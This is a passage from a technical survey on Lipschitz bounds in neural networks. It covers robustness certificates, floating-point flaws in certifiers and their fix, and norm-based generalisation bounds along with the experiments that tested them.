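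The theorem shows that a suitable function exists, but training may not find it, and nearest-neighbour classification may do badly on new images. Leino and colleagues also discuss the difficulty, raised by Todd Huster and colleagues in 2018, that the computed bound may be too large even if a network's true constant is small enough.

The score $|x|-1$, computed with ReLUs, is an example of this difficulty. At $x=3$, the score is 2 and the nearest decision boundary is at $x=1$, so the true radius is 2. But the ReLU form of the absolute value has a spectral product of 2, which halves the certified radius to 1. If ten layers each computed an absolute value this way, the bound would be 1,024 times too large. Sorting activations and the absolute values in LipNeXt avoid this loss. Using them answers the objection for networks designed to be certified, but not for ReLU networks in general.

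### Errors in the certifier

The proof behind a certificate assumes exact arithmetic, but real networks round their results. Brau and colleagues describe flaws that a formal check uncovered in the original GloRo software. In one demonstration, the software certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, even though attacks within that radius succeeded. Brau and colleagues also warn that stopping power iteration too early inflates the certified radius.

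Rounding in the network itself can make a certificate false even when the certifier's own calculations are exact. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested a formally verified certifier that calculates exactly and found false certificates. For normally trained networks, these were at radii of about two millionths or less, too small to matter in practice.

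An attacker who controls the weights can use rounding errors to produce false certificates. Murray added a bias of one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of an MNIST network, then cancelled its effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, and the product bound ignores biases, but rounding errors grew about a millionfold. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at a radius of 0.3. For 24 of these, Murray found another image within that radius that the network classified differently. The same method on CIFAR-10 produced 370 false certificates, 7.9% of the total.

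A Lipschitz bound alone can't fix this, because rounding makes the function discontinuous, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant. Murray bounds the rounding error separately, over the whole ball around the input, and requires a margin large enough to cover both that error and the effect of the perturbation. The stricter check takes only milliseconds per image, and it rejected every false certificate in the tests. It reduced certified accuracy only slightly except on CIFAR-10, where measuring the network's actual rounding errors in advance recovered most of the loss.

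### What a Euclidean ball leaves out

The standard test radii are small. Changing every colour value in a CIFAR image by one brightness step moves the image a distance of 0.217, which is outside a ball of radius 36/255 (about 0.141). For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the same barely visible change has size 1.52, so a certificate at radius 1 doesn't cover it. Moving an object slightly can take an image much further. Shifting a full-height vertical edge between black and white by one pixel in a CIFAR image changes 96 colour values from 0 to 1, a distance of about 9.8.

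Dividing a Euclidean certificate's radius by the square root of the number of pixel values converts it into an ∞-norm certificate, which allows every pixel value to change by up to the new radius. The median radius of 1.02 that Tsuzuku and colleagues certified becomes 0.036. A slower method designed for the ∞-norm certified a radius of 0.1 on more than 94% of examples with the same network architecture.

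The argument from margin to radius works for any distance in which one can bound the network's Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues cite a 2025 method for text that measures distance by the number of characters inserted, deleted or replaced. A single evaluation then certifies that no attack with fewer than a given number of edits can change the prediction. Each certificate covers only the kind of change its distance measures, so protection against both typing errors and paraphrases, or both pixel noise and rotations, requires a separate argument for each.

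## Turning the bound into a guarantee on unseen data

The generalisation gap is a network's average loss on new examples minus its average loss on its training examples. A generalisation bound gives an upper limit on this gap without using new data, assuming that training and test examples are drawn independently from the same distribution. The product of layerwise norms appears in many such bounds, but always together with some other measure of the layers' size.

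If we fix a network before looking at the data, its gap is easy to bound. The training loss is then an average of $n$ independent numbers, so it typically lies within order $1/\sqrt n$ of its expected value. Training breaks this argument, because it searches for a network that does well on these particular examples. The usual remedy is uniform convergence: bounding the gap of every network that training might produce, all at once. With $M$ candidate networks and losses between 0 and 1, every gap is below

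$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(M/\delta)}{2n}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. For a million candidates, 10,000 examples and $\delta=0.01$, this is 0.03.

### Covering numbers

A class of networks with real-valued weights is infinite, but many of its members compute nearly the same function. The covering number $\mathcal N(\varepsilon)$ is the smallest number of functions such that every function in the class lies within $\varepsilon$ of one of them, measured by the root-mean-square difference of their outputs. It can replace $M$ if we accept an extra error of order $\varepsilon$. Jacot and colleagues prove a version for squared error. If no output or target is longer than $B$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

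$$\sqrt{\text{test loss}}-\sqrt{\text{training loss}}$$
$$\le\;\min_\varepsilon\Big(2\varepsilon+B\sqrt{\frac{8\ln\mathcal N(\varepsilon)}{n}}\Big)+7.4\,B\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{n}} .$$

The bound is useful only if $\ln\mathcal N(\varepsilon)$ grows slowly as $\varepsilon$ shrinks.

### How errors pass through the blocks

To cover a class of deep networks, one can cover each block separately and combine the results. Suppose we replace the blocks $f_1,\dots,f_L$ by approximations $g_1,\dots,g_L$, where $g_\ell$ differs from $f_\ell$ by at most $e_\ell$ on the inputs it receives. Let $C_\ell$ be the Lipschitz constant of $f_\ell$. Swap in the approximations one at a time, starting at the input:

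1. When we swap block $\ell$, its input stays the same, so its output moves by at most $e_\ell$.
2. All later blocks are still the originals, so they enlarge this change by at most $C_{\ell+1}\cdots C_L$.
3. Adding up the changes from all $L$ swaps gives

$$\|f_L\circ\cdots\circ f_1(x)-g_L\circ\cdots\circ g_1(x)\|\;\le\;\sum_{\ell=1}^L e_\ell\,C_{\ell+1}\cdots C_L .$$

The approximations don't need Lipschitz constants of their own, because each change passes only through original blocks.

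For example, take three blocks with constants 2, 3 and 1/2 that all send zero to zero, and inputs of length at most 1. Suppose each approximation has an error of 1% of the largest input its block can receive. Block 2 receives inputs of length up to 2, and block 3 receives inputs of length up to 6. (This ignores the slight effect of earlier approximations on those lengths.)

| Block | Lipschitz constant | Error $e_\ell$ | Product of later constants | Effect on the output |
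| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 0.01 | 1.5 | 0.015 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.06 | 1 | 0.060 |

The output moves by at most 0.085. The blocks $2x$, $3x$ and $x/2$ reach this limit, since adding 0.01, 0.02 and 0.06 to their outputs changes the final result from $3x$ to $3x+0.085$.

The full product enters the bound because the constants of later blocks multiply a block's error, and the constants of earlier blocks limit how large its input, and so its error, can be. Each block's effect is therefore its error relative to the size of its input, times the product of all the other constants.

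If $\mathcal N_\ell$ functions cover block $\ell$, then $\mathcal N_1\cdots\mathcal N_L$ combinations cover the network. The logarithms of the covering numbers therefore add, and the Lipschitz constants determine how accurate each block's cover has to be.

### Why a Lipschitz bound alone is too weak

When there are many inputs, the class of all functions with a given Lipschitz constant is far too large for us to skip the blocks and cover it directly. We can divide the unit cube in $d$ dimensions into small cubes of side $s$ and place a bump in each one that points up or down, with height at any point equal to the distance to the small cube's boundary. Every choice of signs gives a function with Lipschitz constant 1, so there are $2^{(1/s)^d}$ such functions. Examples in one small cube don't help determine the sign in another, so learning the function takes examples in most of them. With $s=0.1$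 and ten inputs, there are ten billion small cubes.

Jacot and colleagues give a corresponding upper bound on the number of examples needed. For functions of $d$ inputs with $\nu$ bounded derivatives, their bound guarantees a root-mean-square error of $\varepsilon$ after about $\varepsilon^{-(2+d/\nu)}$ examples. With one derivative, ten inputs and $\varepsilon=0.1$, this is about $10^{12}$ examples.

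The F1-norm avoids the exponential. A block with F1-norm $R$ is $R$ times a weighted average of unit-size neurons. Draw $m$ of these neurons at random, with probabilities equal to their weights, and average them instead. On inputs of length up to $r$, the error is of order $Rr/\sqrt m$, as for any average of random samples. About $(Rr/\varepsilon)^2$ neurons are therefore enough, however wide the block is. Specifying one neuron takes about as many numbers as the block has inputs and outputs together, so

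$$\ln\mathcal N(\varepsilon)\;\approx\;\Big(\frac{Rr}{\varepsilon}\Big)^2(d_{\text{in}}+d_{\text{out}})$$

up to constant and logarithmic factors. The dimension is now a factor and no longer an exponent.

One could also use the F1-norm to bound error propagation, but it can be far larger than the Lipschitz constant, as it is for the zig-zag, and multiplying it across blocks would compound the excess. The better bounds therefore use a norm of the bounded-variation type to cover each block, and Lipschitz constants to bound how errors propagate through later blocks.

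### A bound from spectral norms and margins

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, used error propagation to bound the test error of classifiers. They work with layers instead of blocks. For a ReLU network without biases and inputs of length at most $r$, with high probability and for every margin $\gamma>0$, the test error is at most the share of training examples with margin at most $\gamma$, plus a term of order

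$$\frac{r}{\gamma\sqrt n}\;\prod_k\|W_k\|_2\;\Big(\sum_k\Big(\frac{\|W_k-M_k\|_{\text{row}}}{\|W_k\|_2}\Big)^{2/3}\Big)^{3/2},$$

leaving out logarithmic factors and a small term for the confidence level.

- The product of spectral norms appears divided by the margin, as in a robustness certificate. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) points out that the bound would be invalid without the product, because one could then shrink it just by scaling up the weights, and with them the margins.
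- The norm $\|\cdot\|_{\text{row}}$ adds up the Euclidean lengths of a matrix's rows. It measures how hard the layer is to cover, as the F1-norm does for a block.
- The reference matrices $M_k$ can be anything chosen before seeing the data, such as zero, the initial weights or, for a residual network, the identity. A layer that stays close to its reference adds little.
- The exponents come from dividing the permitted error among the layers. If covering layer $k$ to accuracy $e_k$ costs $a_k^2/e_k^2$ and the errors must sum to $\varepsilon$, the cheapest division costs $(\sum_k a_k^{2/3})^3/\varepsilon^2$.

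For ten orthogonal matrices of size 100 by 100, the product of spectral norms is 1, but the last factor is $10^{3/2}\times100\approx3{,}162$. With inputs of length 1 and a margin of 1, the term falls below 1 only with more than ten million training examples. With fewer, the bound is vacuous because test error cannot exceed 1.

Bartlett and colleagues used the bound to compare tasks instead of computing a guarantee. They trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10, first with the real labels and then with random ones. A large network can fit both, but it can generalise only from the real labels. The product of spectral norms was larger with random labels and correlated closely with the gap between test and training error. The product kept growing after the test error had levelled off, but dividing it by the margins removed this growth. The normalised margins also indicated that MNIST was much easier than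 CIFAR-10, and that CIFAR-100 was about as hard as CIFAR-10 with random labels.

These results suggest that the bound varies with the difficulty of the data, but they don't show that it can predict which of two networks trained on the same data will generalise better.

### A bound from F1-norms and true block constants

Theorem 2 of Jacot and colleagues is for regression and returns to blocks. Suppose block $\ell$ maps $d_{\ell-1}$ coordinates to $d_\ell$, and has F1-norm at most $R_\ell$ and Lipschitz constant at most $C_\ell$. Then for large $n$

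$$\sqrt{\text{test loss}}-\sqrt{\text{training loss}}$$
$$\lesssim\;c_0\sqrt{\frac{Br}{\sqrt n}\;C_1\cdots C_L\sum_{\ell=1}^L\frac{R_\ell}{C_\ell}\sqrt{d_\ell+d_{\ell-1}}}\;+\;7.4\,B\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{n}} .$$

They give $c_0\approx14.6$, although the steps of their proof seem to lead to about 25. The ratio $R_\ell/C_\ell$ corresponds to the relative error in the three-block example. Each block contributes the full product of Lipschitz constants, with its own constant replaced by its F1-norm. The number of neurons inside a block doesn't appear in the bound. If the training loss is close to zero, the guaranteed test loss falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$.

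This bound replaces the spectral norms in the bound of Bartlett and colleagues with the blocks' true Lipschitz constants, which can be much smaller. It also drops the exponents 2/3 and 3/2, so for $L$ similar blocks the sum grows like $L$ instead of $L^{3/2}$. It can drop them because the randomly drawn neurons give nearly uncorrelated errors in different blocks, so the squares of the errors add up, not the errors themselves.

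The new bound isn't always smaller, because it includes the number of coordinates between blocks. To apply it to an ordinary network, Jacot and colleagues split each middle weight matrix in two, which makes this number the rank of the matrix. For the ten orthogonal matrices above, with a constant of 1 for every block, the new sum is about 12,700 and the older factor is 3,162. If each matrix instead has rank 3, with three singular values equal to 1 and rows of equal length, the new sum is about 110 and the older factor about 550. These figures leave out constants and logarithms, and the two theorems use different losses. The new bound is therefore smaller when the matrices have low rank, which weight decay favours in theory, though large models at the usual settings often stay close to full rank.

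### What composition gains

Splitting a function into blocks can greatly reduce the number of examples needed to learn it. Suppose the true function first maps 15 inputs to 3 numbers by a function with 8 derivatives, then maps these to the output by a function with only 2. The whole function has 15 inputs and only 2 derivatives, and the general rate at which the squared error falls for such functions is $n^{-0.21}$, so halving the error takes 27 times as much data. Jacot and colleagues prove a rate of $n^{-0.4}$ for chains of blocks, so halving the error takes less than 6 times as much.

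This guarantee assumes infinitely wide blocks and a training method that finds the best solution to a penalised problem. The penalty contains the blocks' true Lipschitz constants, which are hard to compute. Replacing them with products of spectral norms gives a slower rate if two or more blocks are hard to learn, because approximating a rough function can require very large weights even when its slope is moderate.

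In their experiments, Jacot and colleagues trained 12-layer networks with ordinary weight decay on up to 50,000 examples of such two-step functions. Deep networks learned faster than shallow ones and kernel methods on certain tasks, in line with the theory. The bound of Theorem 2 was about ten million times the actual test error, but as the number of examples grew, it fell at close to the same rate as the error.

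Jacot and colleagues also compared several bounds on the same kind of task, leaving out constant factors. Only the version with Lipschitz constants seemed to fall as the training set grew, while all the older bounds and the version with spectral norms rose. They warn that the curves were too noisy for a confident conclusion. They estimated the Lipschitz constants from Jacobians at 100 random points, so the plotted values are not guaranteed bounds.

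### The cost of depth

An older way to bound the gap removes one layer at a time, which learning theorists call peeling. Each ReLU costs a factor of 2, so a network with $K$ weight matrices picks up a factor of $2^K$ on top of the product of Frobenius norms. Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017), in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, reduced this factor to about $\sqrt K$. Their trick is to peel the layers inside an exponential and take a logarithm at the end. The factors of 2 then contribute only $\ln(2^K)=K\ln2$, and a suitable choice of scale reduces this to a square root. The resulting bound for a network with one output is

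$$\frac{r\,\big(\sqrt{2K\ln2}+1\big)\prod_k\|W_k\|_F}{\sqrt n} .$$

For 20 layers, the factor falls from about a million to 6.3.

The product of Frobenius norms can still grow exponentially with depth. A 100 × 100 orthogonal matrix has spectral norm 1 and Frobenius norm 10, so ten of them have a Frobenius product of $10^{10}$. Bartlett and colleagues' bound is far smaller in this case, though for a network with $K$ layers it always grows at least like $K^{3/2}$ times the product of spectral norms.

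Golowich and colleagues also derive a bound with no explicit dependence on depth or width, but it is small only if the product of Frobenius norms stays bounded as layers are added. They call this condition quite restrictive in practice. For example, if each of $K$ layers has Frobenius norm 2, the product is $2^K$. Spectral norms alone are not enough to avoid the problem. They prove that the complexity of networks with given spectral norms can grow with the square root of the width, so any size-independent bound must also use some other measure of the layers.

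*Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks* (2023) proves a bound that is independent of width, using only the Frobenius norm of the first layer and the spectral norms of the others. But in the basic case, with norm limit $B$ and target accuracy $\varepsilon$, the number of examples needed is exponential in $B^2/\varepsilon^2$, and a matching lower bound shows that this is unavoidable. For $B=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the exponent is of order 100.

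Recent bounds tend to rely on low rank instead. *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) derives a bound that depends on the effective rank of each layer in the trained network. Unlike parameter-counting bounds, it has no explicit depth factor and uses effective rank in place of width.

### Valid, useful or explanatory

One might claim that such a bound is true, that its value is small enough to be informative, or that it explains why networks generalise. The evidence for these three claims is very different.

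The guarantee is generally accepted as valid if the examples are independent and come from the same distribution as the test data, but it is easy to lose when computing the bound. The computed spectral norms must be upper bounds on the true ones, so power iteration alone isn't enough. Theorem 2 of Jacot and colleagues requires the limits $R_\ell$ and $C_\ell$ to be fixed in advance. To use values measured after training, one must apply the theorem to a grid of possible limits, which adds a logarithmic term.

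The bounds are mostly too large to be informative. If a bound is ten million times too large and falls like $1/\sqrt n$, closing the gap with data alone would take $10^{14}$ times as many examples. The looseness that Khromov and Singh measured for ResNet50 suggests that the problem is worse for large image classifiers. Path norms avoid some of the looseness of spectral products. Antoine Gonon and colleagues studied path-norm bounds for ImageNet models in 2023, and Jacot and colleagues cite that work as evidence that bounds of this type are typically orders of magnitude too large.

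Recent papers disagree about whether norm-based bounds give non-vacuous guarantees. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) describes these bounds as generally vacuous, or impossible to compute because they contain unknown constants or require bounded inputs. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) says that they require the norms of the trained weights, which nobody can yet derive in advance. However, *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* (2026) says that norm-based PAC-Bayesian bounds give non-vacuous estimates for practical networks.

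A PAC-Bayesian bound concerns the average error of a network whose weights have random noise added to them, which probably explains much of the disagreement. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) say in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* that the numerically small bounds then known applied only to networks compressed, randomised or otherwise modified after training. Bartlett and colleagues show that the PAC-Bayesian version of their bound, which does apply to the original network, is never better than theirs.

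A bound that is far too large could still help to explain generalisation if it rose and fell with the actual generalisation gap. Two large experiments tested whether bounds do this.

### Norm products across thousands of networks

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, trained 2,187 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. They varied seven settings, including depth, width, learning rate, dropout and weight decay, with three choices for each. Every network trained until its training loss reached 0.01, so that differences in fit would not distort the comparison. (Repeated runs and a second dataset brought the total above 10,000.)

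For each measure of complexity, they compared pairs of networks and checked whether the network with the higher value also had the larger generalisation gap. Kendall's $\tau$ is the share of pairs for which this is true minus the share for which it is false. It is 1 for a perfect ranking, 0 for an uninformative one and $-1$ for a perfectly reversed one.

| Measure | All networks | Only depth varies | Only dropout varies | Only weight decay varies |
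| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spectral bound | −0.54 | −0.91 | −0.76 | −0.07 |
| Distance from initial weights | −0.26 | 0.53 | −0.83 | −0.67 |
| Frobenius norm of all weights | 0.07 | 0.33 | −0.52 | 0.12 |
| Path norm | 0.37 | 0.93 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Sharpness | 0.48 | 0.82 | 0.15 | 0.74 |

The spectral bound, similar to that of Bartlett and colleagues, ranked about 77% of pairs incorrectly. The path norm, in a version for deep networks that sums over paths from input to output, ranked about 69% correctly. Sharpness measures how small a change to the weights, relative to their size, raises the training error.

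Depth may explain much of the failure, but it can't explain all of it. The deeper networks in this experiment generalised better, while a product with more factors is usually larger. Jiang and colleagues find that most of the spectral bound's information about the generalisation gap comes from depth. But the bound's correlation with the gap was also negative for each of the other six settings. Using zero instead of the initial weights as the reference matrices made the correlation less negative.

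Another reply is that averages over many settings are a poor test, whether they favour a measure or count against it. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) examined 24 measures derived from the same study, using 1.6 million comparisons. Each measure always predicted the wrong direction under at least one set of conditions. The positive average for path norms is therefore weak evidence that they explain generalisation. *Position* (2025) also argues that many generalisation measures are fragile.

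The negative correlation is also compatible with Khromov and Singh's finding that the spectral product and the test loss peak at about the same network width. They varied only the width, over a wide range that included networks too small to fit their data, whereas Jiang and colleagues compared networks that all fitted theirs.

### Norms that grow with the training set

More training data should make a generalisation bound smaller. Nagarajan and Kolter tested this by training fully connected networks, with five layers of width 1,024, on different numbers $n$ of MNIST images. They used a batch size of 1 and stopped when 99% of the training images had a margin of at least 10. The test error fell like $n^{-0.43}$, but the product of spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to $n$. The bound of Bartlett and colleagues and the related PAC-Bayesian bound both grew at least as fast as $n^{0.68}$.

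With ten times as much data, the test error fell by a factor of 2.7 while the bounds rose by a factor of at least 4.8. A larger margin $\gamma$ didn't remove the growth. The growth was less of a problem with larger batches, so the result depends on the training method, but a bound that explained generalisation should work for small batches too.

Nagarajan and Kolter argue that the fault lies in uniform convergence itself. Their simplest example is a linear classifier with two classes, $y=1$ and $y=-1$. Each input has a few signal coordinates, which determine the class, and a very large number of coordinates containing only random noise. A single training step adds up all the training inputs, each multiplied by its label. Here are the resulting scores, multiplied by $y$ so that a positive number means a correct answer:

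| Input | From the signal | From the noise | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training example | 4 | about 32 | about 36 |
| New example | 4 | about 0 | about 4 |
| Training example with its noise reversed | 4 | about −32 | about −28 |

The classifier gets almost every new example right, but it gets every example wrong in a copy of the training set with the noise reversed. Such a copy is as likely to occur as the original. A uniform convergence bound limits the difference between test error and error on a dataset, and it must hold for all the classifiers at once on nearly every dataset. It can exclude a few datasets, but they must be the same ones for every classifier. The bound must therefore be close to 1, even if we consider only classifiers that training produces and that generalise well.

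They found the same effect in a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden neurons, which learned to separate two spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions. Its test error fell as the training set grew. When they moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match, the network misclassified every moved point.

The theorem applies to two-sided bounds, which limit how far the training error can lie from the test error in either direction. Existing techniques give bounds of this kind, but a truly one-sided method might not be subject to the theorem. The theorem also doesn't contradict the classical result that learnability requires uniform convergence. As *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) explains, that result concerns whole learning problems, whereas the failure here concerns one algorithm on one distribution.

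### After explicit regularisation

Nagarajan and Kolter trained without weight decay or any other explicit penalty, and they say that uniform convergence may still work for networks trained with one. Adding a penalty is the most promising reply to their result, because it can stop the norms from growing and remove the traces of individual examples.

The evidence so far is mixed. Ordinary weight decay had no visible effect on the normalised margins in Bartlett and colleagues' experiments. In Jiang and colleagues' study, the spectral bound was nearly uninformative among networks that differed only in weight decay. That is better than its usual reversed ranking, but it does not support the bound as an explanation. The path norm did better, with a correlation of 0.34.

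Jacot and colleagues used weight decay to train the networks whose bound fell in their noisy comparison. They recommend training past the point where the loss settles, until the norms settle too. Otherwise the random initial weights, which contribute little to the learned function, still inflate the bound.

None of these three studies penalised the product of norms itself. Doing so would be a more direct test, but Jiang and colleagues explain why it might still be inconclusive. The training algorithm is already biased towards some solutions, and nobody can remove this bias. If the penalty failed to improve generalisation, this might be because training was already keeping the product small, or because the penalty had made the loss harder to minimise.
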